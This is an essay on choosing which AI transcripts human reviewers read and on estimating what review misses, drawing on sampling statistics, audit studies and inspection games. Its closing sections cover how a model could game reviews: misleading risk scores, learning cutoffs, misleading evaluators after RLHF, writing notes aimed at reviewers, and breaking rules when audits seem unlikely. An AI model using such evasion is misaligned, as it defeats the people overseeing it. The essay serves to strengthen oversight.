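The US Internal Revenue Service uses separate quotas for random and risk-based audits. It audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it chooses others by risk to collect unpaid tax. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether a single scheme could do both. They ran each method on audit records from 2006 to 2014, selecting 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

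| Selection | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| One draw, weighted by risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

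The fourth row is the joint scheme, which sorts returns into bands by predicted risk, favours the riskier bands, and picks at random within each. It found about as much money as the quota scheme in the third row, and its estimates varied less because they could use more of the audits. The differences in revenue among the first four rows could be due to chance.

This slightly favours the joint approach, but random selection will sacrifice more in AI oversight than it did in the tax audits. Nearly half of the random audits changed the tax owed by at least $200, and random selection collected 29% as much as selecting by predicted amount. In the worked week, reading a transcript chosen at random finds a bad one only 1/500 as often as reading one chosen by review value, so moving a tenth of the budget from review value to random selection loses almost a tenth of the catches.

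A joint score wastes fewer readings on overlap, but its trade-offs are in the weights, where few people will notice them. Anyone can check a quota by counting. If a manager cuts the random slice from 60 to 20, the change is obvious. Changing a weight from 5 to 2.5 looks minor, but it would drop C from a selection of two. Quotas also waste readings, since the uncertainty quota takes 30 transcripts even in a week when the monitors agree about almost everything. The best compromise is probably to set quotas for the main purposes and use a joint score inside the coverage quota.

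### When reading times differ

If the budget is in hours, the greedy algorithm can select transcripts by gain per minute. But as with review value, it can then pick a short transcript that leaves too little time for a far more valuable long one, so the rule on its own doesn't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible score.

The usual fix is to compare the finished selection with the best single transcript and keep whichever scores higher. In *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β⋆≈0.42944*, Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) proved that this guarantees about 42.9% of the best possible score and no more. The algorithm must skip any transcript that doesn't fit, because stopping there lowers the guarantee to 35.8%. It must also divide the gain by the reading time itself, because dividing by the square root of the time, for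 example, leaves no guarantee.

Greedy+Max, from *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019), guarantees at least half of the best possible score. At each step it also tries adding the best single transcript that fits, and it keeps the best selection found.

The worst cases occur only when some transcripts take up much of the budget. If none takes more than 10%, choosing by gain per minute alone guarantees at least 59% of the maximum gain. Small quotas make this condition harder to meet. A two-hour transcript takes 6% of the 2,000 minutes in the worked week, but 40% of the 300 minutes in the coverage quota. If that is the longest transcript, the guarantee is 61% for the whole budget and 45% for the coverage quota. A team with many long transcripts could fill its coverage quota once a month instead of every week.

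### Minimums for categories

None of these guarantees ensures that anyone reads a long agent run, or a transcript from a newly released model. A team can require this by setting a minimum and a maximum for each category. *Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization* (El Halabi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple algorithm for this. At each step, it adds the transcript with the highest gain among those that still leave enough places to meet every minimum.

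With two readings from the pool of ten and a minimum of one from C, the procedure picks A first. Choosing B next would leave no place for C, so it picks C. The team can see that the minimum lowers the unweighted coverage score by 1.6, from 8.4 to 6.8. A weight of 5 on C led to the same two readings, but less transparently.

The algorithm guarantees at least half the best score that any selection within the limits can reach. In tests on tasks such as recommending films and summarising data, El Halabi and colleagues found that such limits lowered the score only slightly. But each transcript must belong to only one category. If transcripts can belong to three or more, even checking whether any selection meets all the limits is NP-hard. A team should therefore choose one field, such as the type of agent, instead of setting minimums on every field it records.

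### Changing the plan after a find

When a reviewer finds a transcript in which an agent turns off an audit log, the next one to read is probably a similar one. Active search is the problem of finding as many members of a rare class as possible with a limited number of labels. The simplest rule, which *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) calls "most-likely positive", is to read the transcript that is most likely to be another case.

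The first example takes the most readings to find. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) notes that finding a single member of a very rare class can use up an entire labelling budget. At the base rate of the worked week, reading at random would take ten weeks on average to find one bad transcript, so a confirmed case is too useful to set aside until the next selection.

Searching near one failure for too long also has a drawback, because a developer learns less from the tenth example than from the first. Nguyen and Garnett (2022) account for this in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*. In their main experiments, finding m examples of a class is worth ln(m + 1), so the first example adds 0.69 and the eleventh adds 0.09.

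Suppose one transcript has a 60% chance of being another case of the known failure, and another has a 10% chance of being the first case of a new kind. The expected gain from reviewing the possible new kind is 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069. If seven cases of the known failure have been found, the expected gain from looking for an eighth is 0.6 × ln(9/8) = 0.071, so the reviewer should keep looking for the known failure. After eight cases, the expected gain falls to 0.6 × ln(10/9) = 0.063, and the reviewer should try the new kind.

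This rule accounts for only the next reading. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) proves that such a rule can do arbitrarily worse than one that looks slightly further ahead, because a reading that finds nothing bad can still show where to look next. Nguyen and Garnett prove that no practical algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best result. For each transcript, their own method estimates what the remaining readings would find after each possible verdict, then picks the transcript with the best average. In their experiments, which included a search for drug candidates, it found more varied sets of targets than the alternatives did.

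A review team can use a simpler routine. When it finds a harmful transcript, it can search that transcript's neighbours using whatever remains of the coverage and uncertainty quotas, but not the random slice. It can stop after, say, ten harmless transcripts in a row, which would happen only 11% of the time if one in five of the remaining neighbours were harmful. The team then returns to coverage and counts the group it has just searched as covered.

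Over longer periods, a team can also give more readings to the methods that have been finding the most bad transcripts. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) describes an algorithm that adjusts each method's share after every result and keeps it between a minimum and a maximum. Oversight needs the minimum because a method that finds 0.03 bad transcripts a week would otherwise soon lose its share.

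### Mixes for four situations

No experiment has compared these mixes, and the numbers are judgements about which purpose matters most in each situation. The random slice stays at 60 in every mix so that the team can compare weeks.

| Situation | Review value | Uncertainty | Coverage | Search near known failures | Random | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 40 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 60 | Its failure modes are unfamiliar, and the monitor's scores may not suit it |
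| Stable deployment | 80 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | The monitor recognises most of the common harms |
| After an incident | 50 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 60 | Other cases of the same failure may still be doing damage |
| High-stakes traffic | 100 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 60 | Each missed case is costly, so severity should count heavily and each kind of risky action needs a minimum |

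## Estimating what the review missed

In the example week, reviewers read the 80 transcripts with the highest review value and find that about 20 of them, or 25%, are bad. The monitor selected those transcripts because they looked suspicious, so 25% is not a direct estimate of the share of bad transcripts in the whole pool. The true share in the pool is 0.05%.

The queue would look the same even if the monitor missed many more bad transcripts. Suppose the unflagged transcripts included 5,000 bad ones instead of 100. Recall would drop from 80% to 7%, but the monitor would raise the same 10,000 flags and reviewers would find the same 20 bad transcripts. Trends in the queue are also hard to interpret. If the share of bad transcripts in the queue rises from 25% to 35%, the model may be behaving worse, or someone may have improved the filter.

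### Weighting finds by their chance of selection

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, corrects for unequal chances of selection. If πᵢ is the inclusion probability of transcript i, and yᵢ is 1 if the transcript is bad and 0 if it is harmless, the estimated number of bad transcripts is

Σ_{i ∈ S} yᵢ / πᵢ.

If a bad transcript had a 1 in 100 chance of being selected for review and was selected, it counts as 100 bad transcripts. Adding up these counts gives an estimate that is right on average for the number of bad transcripts in the pool, because each one has a chance πᵢ of being selected and adds 1/πᵢ if it is, for an average contribution of 1.

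Nearly all of the 60 readings in the random slice fall on unflagged transcripts, so suppose for simplicity that the team draws all 60 from those 990,000. Each bad transcript that reviewers find then adds 16,500 to the estimated number of bad unflagged transcripts. The true number is 100. In 99.4% of weeks, reviewers find none and the estimate is 0. About once every three years, they find one and the estimate is 16,500. The estimates average 100, but each week's estimate is far from that.

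If transcripts are selected independently, the variance of the estimate is the sum of (1/πᵢ − 1) over all the bad transcripts. Here each bad transcript adds about 16,500, for a total of 1.65 million. The standard deviation, or typical size of the error, is the square root of that, about 1,280. Reducing it to 50 would require reading about 40,000 transcripts a week.

The weights matter most when a company samples some traffic much more heavily than the rest. In April 2026, Anthropic reported sampling 25% of traffic from the most common agent scaffolds and 0.2% of other tool-using traffic. If each sample contained one bad exchange, the raw count would be two, but the first would stand for 4 exchanges and the second for 500. An extra 0.02% sample of all traffic raises the second exchange's chance of selection to about 0.22%, so it would stand for about 455. If people read only some of what the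 monitor selects, the team also has to multiply each exchange's chance of selection by the chance that someone reads it once selected.

Weighting the reviewed transcripts cannot account for those that had no chance of being selected, either because they ranked below the cutoff or because they were missing from the pool, like the fourth incident that Anthropic found.

### What a clean sample rules out

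When reviewers find nothing bad in a random sample, the estimated share of bad transcripts is 0, but many of the unread ones could still be bad. If a share p of the transcripts is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen transcripts are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule of three therefore uses 3/n as an upper bound on p, with 95% confidence.

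| Clean random readings | Upper bound on the bad share | Bad transcripts among 990,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (one week) | 5% | 49,500 |
| 780 (three months) | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| 3,120 (one year) | 0.096% | 950 |
| 29,700 (nine and a half years) | 0.010% | 100 |

The bounds for the longer periods are valid only if the rate stays constant. If a new model arrived four weeks ago, only 240 readings apply to it, and the bound for its traffic is 1.25%.

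Finding one bad transcript in a year of readings would raise the upper bound from 950 to about 1,500 a week, and the best estimate would be 317.

Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, when software helps them find the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. They draw a random sample from the documents the software set aside as irrelevant and count the relevant ones to estimate elusion, which is the share of the set-aside documents that are relevant.

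A low elusion rate can sound more reassuring than it should. In the worked week, elusion is 0.01%. If it were 0.05%, the unflagged pile would still be 99.95% harmless, but it would hold 495 bad transcripts, more than the 400 that the monitor flagged. A team should therefore convert elusion into recall:

recall = flagged bad / (flagged bad + elusion × number unflagged).

At 0.05% elusion, recall is only 45%. Even if a full year of random readings finds no problems, the review could still be missing up to 950 transcripts a week, so the readings would establish only that recall is at least about 30%.

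### Putting random readings where they help most

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, or strata, and draws at random within each. To estimate the total number of bad transcripts with the smallest expected error, a team should make the readings in each stratum proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the size of the stratum and p is its share of bad transcripts. In the worked week, this comes to 1,960 for the flagged transcripts and 9,950 for the unflagged ones. Of 60 readings, 10 should go to flags and 50 to the rest. This lowers the standard deviation of the estimated total from about 2,890 to 1,540, as much as raising a simple random sample from 60 readings to about 210 would.

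Active testing takes this further by giving each item its own chance of selection. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to measure a model's error with few labels. A second model predicts which labels would most improve the estimate's precision. The method samples those items more often, then weights the results to remove the bias this creates. When estimating the number of bad transcripts, if they are rare, the best chance of selecting each transcript is roughly proportional to the square root of its risk of being bad.

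Suppose 90,000 of the unflagged transcripts score just below the monitor's threshold and include 80 of the 100 bad ones it missed. The best way to split 60 readings is then to take 23 from this group and 37 from the other 900,000. The standard deviation of the estimated number of missed bad transcripts falls from about 1,280 to 890.

The gain depends on the monitor's scores correctly indicating where its misses are. If all 60 readings are clean, including the 37 from the low-scoring group, up to 8% of that group could still be bad, or about 73,000 transcripts. With a simple random sample, the upper limit would be 49,500. Teams read unflagged transcripts to find bad ones that the monitor confidently missed, so they should be wary of reading fewer from the low-scoring group.

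### Combining monitor labels with human ones

A monitor can label the whole pool while people label a few hundred transcripts. Prediction-powered inference combines both sets of labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the example of estimating disease prevalence, where a model predicts the diagnosis of everyone in a large study, and reliable diagnoses for a small subset correct the result. For transcripts, the estimated share of bad ones is the share that the monitor labels bad in the whole pool, plus the average difference between the labels (human minus monitor) in a random sample.

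Suppose a team wants to know how often agents claim to have run tests that they skipped. The monitor flags 10% of the transcripts in the pool. Reviewers read 400 random transcripts and find that the monitor raised eight false alarms and missed four cases. The correction is (4 − 8)/400, or −1 percentage point, so the estimate is 9%. Its standard error is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the human labels alone. Without the monitor, reviewers would have to read about 1,100 transcripts to reach the same precision.

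The method helps much less when harms are rare. In the worked week, the monitor's 9,600 false alarms far outnumber the 500 bad transcripts, so correcting the raw flag count would give about 19 times the variance of using human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) summarises a refinement called PPI++, which avoids this by adjusting the weight given to the predictions. Here the best weight would be about 0.04, and the variance would be only 3% lower than with human labels alone.

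Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested the idea on ratings of how polite or offensive people of different ages find a text. They began with human ratings of a uniform random sample, then trained a model to predict where the language model's ratings would be furthest off. They collected more human ratings there, kept every item's chance above zero, and weighted each rating by one over its inclusion probability. These are their results for offensiveness with GPT-5.2, averaged over 20 trials:

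| Method | Intervals that contained the true group average | Average error, in percentage points | Error for people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, no examples | 11.7% | Over 19 | Over 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, a few examples | 53.3% | 14.2 | Over 24 |
| Combined with uniform human sampling | 95.0% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Combined with targeted human sampling | 95.0% | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Adding a few human labels helped a lot. Targeting them helped slightly with the group that GPT-5.2 judged worst, but raised the average error across groups. A review team would face the same trade-off if it moved random readings towards one type of agent.

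The language model's labels are often too inaccurate to use without correction. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of 39,716 comparisons between model responses. The paper trains a classifier to predict which comparisons GPT-5.2 and people will agree on, so that the estimate can rely on the model's labels for those comparisons.

A tempting shortcut is to skip the new human sample and correct the flag count using error rates from an earlier test:

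bad share = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

With the exact rates, this formula gives the right answer for the worked week, 500 bad transcripts. But if the test had put the false-positive rate at 0.90% instead of 0.96%, the formula would give about 1,260, and at 1.00% it would give none. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which examines language models as labellers of online conversations, found that the models' errors varied with the structure of the conversations and that correcting for validated error rates did not fix the results. It recommends letting the model guide which comments people label, but basing the final estimate on the human labels.

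Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that earlier labels don't affect which items people label next. A team that searches near each bad transcript it finds should leave the labels from those searches out of the estimate, or use one of the newer versions that allow for them.

### Seeded cases

Randomly chosen transcripts are rarely bad, so reading them provides little evidence about whether the monitor and reviewers would recognise a bad one. The team tests this directly by placing known bad transcripts, called seeded cases, in the pool and counting how many the monitor and reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff check.

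Anthropic published four such tests of its Claude Code monitor in February 2026. The last column shows how high the true miss rate could be, at 95% confidence, if the seeded cases were a random sample of real ones.

| Seeded cases | Number | Recall | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | 13% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 8% |
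| Other attacks in the same test framework | 46 | 98% | 10% |
| Real transcripts edited by hand | 5 | 100% | 45% |

The edited real transcripts are probably the most realistic, but five are too few to show much. More importantly, none of these sets is a random sample of real failures, so they measure how well the monitor detects failures like the ones someone thought to write.

In the April results, recall depended heavily on the choice of seeds. Anthropic's updated monitor caught all of one set of synthetic transcripts with dangerous or scheming behaviour, and 87% of the attacks in a harder benchmark. When testers put 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless work before those attacks, recall fell to 63%. When they added another 200,000 tokens after the attacks, it fell to 32%, although Anthropic considers that test less like its real set-up. Against the best attack strategy that a METR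 staff member devised, recall was close to zero. These figures can't be averaged to estimate the monitor's recall on real failures, because nobody knows how to weight them.

Seeds should enter before the first monitor so that they test every stage, since later stages can also drop them. In April, Anthropic placed five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic. Its second stage, which removes 95% of the first monitor's flags, kept four of the five. With so few cases, the true survival rate could be from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also regularly changes these filters without retesting their effect on recall.

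Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither got through the second stage to the researchers, probably because that stage concentrates on higher-risk behaviour.

The chance that anyone reads a given bad transcript can therefore be small even when the monitor has high recall. In the worked week, the monitor flags 80% of the bad transcripts and the recheck keeps 80% of those, which leaves 64%. Reviewers then read 80 of the 1,280 transcripts that pass the recheck, or one in 16. If the order among those is no better than random, a typical bad transcript has a 4% chance of being read through the review-value quota, and the reviewer may still fail to recognise it as bad.

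Testing all these stages with people would use up the review budget. Measuring a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 seeds. A team can run that many through the automated stages without involving reviewers, then add perhaps five a week to the human queue, which tests the reviewers 260 times a year. Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeds but not which transcripts they are. The team must also remove the seeds from its counts before estimating how often real failures occur.

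### What outsiders can check

GovAI argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have published too little for outsiders to judge how effective their offline monitoring is. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks ultimately reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

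Anthropic's test with five transcripts partly answers the first criticism, but it is too small to settle the matter, and it stops before the reviewer's verdict. GovAI recommends that companies:

1. Report what fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate.
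4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks that a misaligned model might attempt.

Multiplying the first three fractions gives a rough estimate of the overall chance that the company catches an attack. For example, if it monitors 50% of outputs and sends 60% of the attacks among them to human reviewers, who escalate 70% of those, it catches 21% of attacks. The fifth recommendation is the hardest to meet, and the other figures are meaningless unless the company meets it.

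An outside reviewer with more access may reach a less favourable view than readers of the published figures. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August report on behalf of METR. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

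Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The review is useful as an outside opinion, but the reviewers didn't place new seeded cases in the pipeline or draw a random sample of transcripts.

### Misses by the reviewers

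The estimates so far assume that a person who reads a bad transcript recognises it. Research on visual search gives reason to doubt this when bad cases are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

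Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

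Reading a long transcript differs from searching an image, so these numbers may not carry over. But bad transcripts are far rarer in the random slice, at 0.05%, than targets were in any of the 2005 tests. If reviewers miss 30% of them, the team has to divide its estimates and upper bounds by 0.7, which raises the bound after a clean year from 950 missed transcripts a week to about 1,360.

False alarms can distort the estimate even more. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless transcripts bad, reading 60 random transcripts a week produces an average of 0.6 false alarms. Each counts as 16,500 bad transcripts in the estimate, so the average estimate would be about 10,000 when the true number is 100.

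Reviewers can also dismiss a monitor's valid flags as false positives. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that this had happened in some cases with flags on flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. As a result, some of the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It gave no error rate, but a reviewer who has learned that 96% of flags are false could easily make the same mistake with transcripts from deployment.

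#### How reviewer accuracy changes the workload

Less accurate reviewers may need to read more. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, studied agents that answer questions about patients' medical records. An agent's answer goes to a clinician if the agent's stated confidence is below a threshold. The reliability of the whole system is

share accepted × agent's accuracy on those + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy.

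Suppose the target is 80% overall accuracy, and the agent is right on 75% of the answers it keeps, whatever the threshold. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, they need to handle a third of the cases. At 85%, they need to handle half, and at 80%, all of them.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases and set thresholds for a range of reliability targets. The average share of cases sent to reviewers depended heavily on how accurate the researchers assumed them to be:

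| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Average share reviewed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 38.9% |

No clinicians reviewed cases in this experiment, so the table shows what follows from each assumption, not how accurate reviewers are. It also assumes that accuracy stays constant, but the cases that agents send to people may be harder than average, and a heavier workload could make reviewers less accurate.

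One of the study's measures, the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a review plan still meets its target, would be useful in any plan. For a reliability target of 76%, this minimum was 69% with Claude Opus 5 and 89% with GPT-5.6-Luna. A team could compare the minimum for its own plan with its reviewers' accuracy on seeded cases.

#### Mixing cases and reading twice

Shuffling the quotas into one queue helps keep reviewers motivated. It should also reduce the prevalence effect, because about 12% of the readings in the mixed queue are bad, compared with almost none in the random slice. The benefit depends on reviewers not knowing which quota a transcript came from, so the queue should hide monitor scores until they give a verdict.

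Feedback can also help. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to reduce these errors failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept people more alert when targets were rare afterwards. A review team could start each shift with a few seeded cases and show the correct answers straight away.

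A second reviewer reading the same transcript also catches some misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bad transcripts independently, 9% get past both. In practice, they will probably struggle with the same cases. If 15% of bad transcripts are too subtle for either to recognise, and their other misses are independent, about 18% get past both.

Double reading can also help estimate how many bad transcripts both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 bad transcripts in a set, the second finds 18, and 15 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 15 of the first one's 20, or 75%, which suggests that the second reviewer's 18 are about 75% of all the bad transcripts, for a total of about 24. Together they found 23, so they probably missed one. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same transcripts.

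Reading every transcript twice would halve the number that a team can cover. Second readings are more useful for checking every apparent find in the random slice and a random sample of the flags that reviewers dismissed. At the error rate above, checking the apparent finds would take less than one extra reading a week. The second reader shouldn't see the first verdict.

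## Selection when the model can influence it

The model under review produces the pool of outputs, so the monitor's scores, the embeddings and the number of similar transcripts all depend partly on what the model writes and how often it acts. The selection methods described so far treat the pool as fixed. If the model's behaviour shifts in response to review, a method that used to work can stop finding harm without any sign of a problem in the review queue.

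A model might work out which outputs people tend to read and behave differently in the rest. Training that rewards outputs reviewers approve can produce the same result without the model planning it.

### How each method fares under manipulation

| Method | What the model can affect | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking | The wording and reasoning behind the score | Harm that scores below the cutoff has no chance of review |
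| Uncertainty sampling | How ambiguous an output looks | Ambiguous but harmless outputs fill the queue |
| Facility location | Embeddings, and the size of each group | A harmless neighbour stands in for a harmful transcript |
| k-centre | Embeddings | Harmless oddities fill the queue |
| Random draws from a DPP | Embeddings and quality scores | A harmful transcript's chance of selection falls, though usually not to zero |
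| Uniform random selection | The size of the pool | Every transcript's chance falls as the pool grows |

Risk ranking is the method most vulnerable to the model's influence, because one misleading score is enough to keep a transcript out of review. The model can also easily learn a fixed cutoff if people follow up on everything above it and nothing below it. But risk ranking is still the best way to find harm that the model doesn't disguise.

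Uncertainty sampling fails in the same way when the monitor is confidently wrong. Coverage methods don't need the monitor's score, but they rely on similarities computed from the model's own text. Only uniform random selection gives every transcript the same chance of being reviewed, whatever it contains.

### Training pressure without intent

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how ordinary training affects human review. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people would rate highly, usually with an automated substitute for human raters. One model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more when they were right.

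Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share of outputs that were correct. In one of the two question-answering set-ups, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. In programming, their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 18 points.

Wen and colleagues did not design the rewards to encourage deception. They had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests to check programs, so the programming reward depended on passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but still contained errors. The study used small models and hurried evaluators, so the effect may not be the same size in current systems.

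This pressure can distort a team's review results. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs a week, half obvious and half subtle. Reviewers read them all and recognise 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each round of training then removes exactly the behaviour that reviewers recognised.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All harmful outputs | Reviewers recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 100 | 45 |
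| After one round | 10 | 45 | 55 | 12.5 |
| After two rounds | 2 | 40.5 | 42.5 | 5.7 |

Training reduced the harm by 58%, but the number of finds fell by 87%. A team that judged progress by its finds would therefore think the model had improved much more than it had.

Anthropic saw signs of similar pressure in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training environments.

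Deliberate gaming and training pressure need different remedies. Hiding the selection rule may stop a model from reacting to it, but does nothing about training pressure, which depends on the reviewers' verdicts. Tests for one may also miss the other. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, and it did no better than chance on their own models.

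### An inspection game

Game theory offers a way to work out how much review would be enough to deter deliberate violations. An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and another party that may gain by breaking a rule. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious work on these games to arms control studies in the early 1960s.

Let G be the gain from an undetected violation and L the loss if caught. A reviewer reads the transcript with probability p and recognises the violation with probability d, so the chance of being caught is pd. If obeying the rule is worth 0, a violation is worth

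(1 − pd) × G − pd × L

on average. This is negative, and violation doesn't pay, when

pd > G / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 9, the chance of being caught must exceed 10%. If reviewers recognise 80% of violations, p must exceed 12.5%.

In the worked example, people read 60 randomly chosen transcripts out of a million each week, so an unflagged transcript has a 0.006% chance of review, about 1/2,000 of the 12.5% needed. To close the gap, either people would have to read 125,000 transcripts a week or the loss would have to be about 20,800 times the gain. Even with the review-value quota, reviewers would read only about 4% of bad transcripts.

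The threshold also rises as reviewers become easier to mislead. The evaluators in the question-answering experiment rejected 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% after. With those values of d, p would have to exceed 17% before training and 29% after. If d falls below 10%, even reading every transcript is not enough.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a model that obeys the rule can still be punished. If reviewers wrongly punish 10% of the harmless transcripts they read, and the loss is again 9, p must exceed about 14% instead of 12.5%.

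#### Ticket inspectors in Munich

An average review rate can hide large differences in who gets inspected. Avenhaus applies the theory to fare dodging on public transport in Munich. Dodging costs as much as paying, on average, when the chance of inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. Munich's inspection rate was close to this ratio, and the theory predicts that fines would then cover the cost of the inspectors. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half of it.

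One reason, Avenhaus suggests, was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. Another was that inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how often people travelled. Similarly, a 1% average review rate would mean little if a model could tell which sessions were unlikely to be reviewed.

The timing of inspections also matters. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to a random schedule gets the inspected party to act legally for as long as inspections remain. A team that used up its weekly reviews by Wednesday would leave the rest of the week unprotected. Drawing the sample after the week ends avoids this but delays detection.

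### Whether models respond to penalties

The 12.5% threshold assumes that the inspected party weighs gains against losses. It is unclear what L would be for a language model, or whether a model would act to avoid retraining or shutdown the way a passenger acts to avoid a fine.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how twelve models respond to fines on a company. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant whose instructions included a rule to buy from environmentally certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The table shows how often three of the models chose a certified vendor when the rule was phrased as a command:

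| Model | No mention of a fine | Unlikely audit, $2,400 fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Once it was told the audit probability and the fine, it behaved much as the inspection game predicts, but it had followed the rule perfectly without that information. GPT-OSS-120B followed the rule in both cases. Announcing a weak inspection scheme could therefore make some models behave worse than saying nothing.

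Other parts of the context also had large effects. Under one weakly enforced version of the rule, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. When a user mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models. Okamoto and colleagues ran each condition only 25 times, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. The fines applied to the company, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would respond to consequences for themselves.

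Evidence from a simulated town is less encouraging about penalties for agents. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) let agents built on a Grok model report one another's crimes, and the simulation sanctioned offenders. In the study where agents could file reports from anywhere, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. That result mostly reflects the behavior of a single agent whose prompt had pushed it towards crime. This agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions.

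Refusing harmful actions before they took effect worked much better. Strict rules blocked all 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the system they tested, although they registered their plans in advance and published the data. Blocking works only for actions that a rule can define ahead of time, so it can't replace review.

#### Detection without deterrence

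Review is useful even if it doesn't deter violations, because repeated violations give reviewers repeated chances to catch one. If each act independently has a 1% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of 100 acts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and the first catch comes after 100 acts on average. Catching a model once can also be more useful than catching a human once, because every copy of the model has the same weights and the developer can search the other copies' work for the same behaviour.

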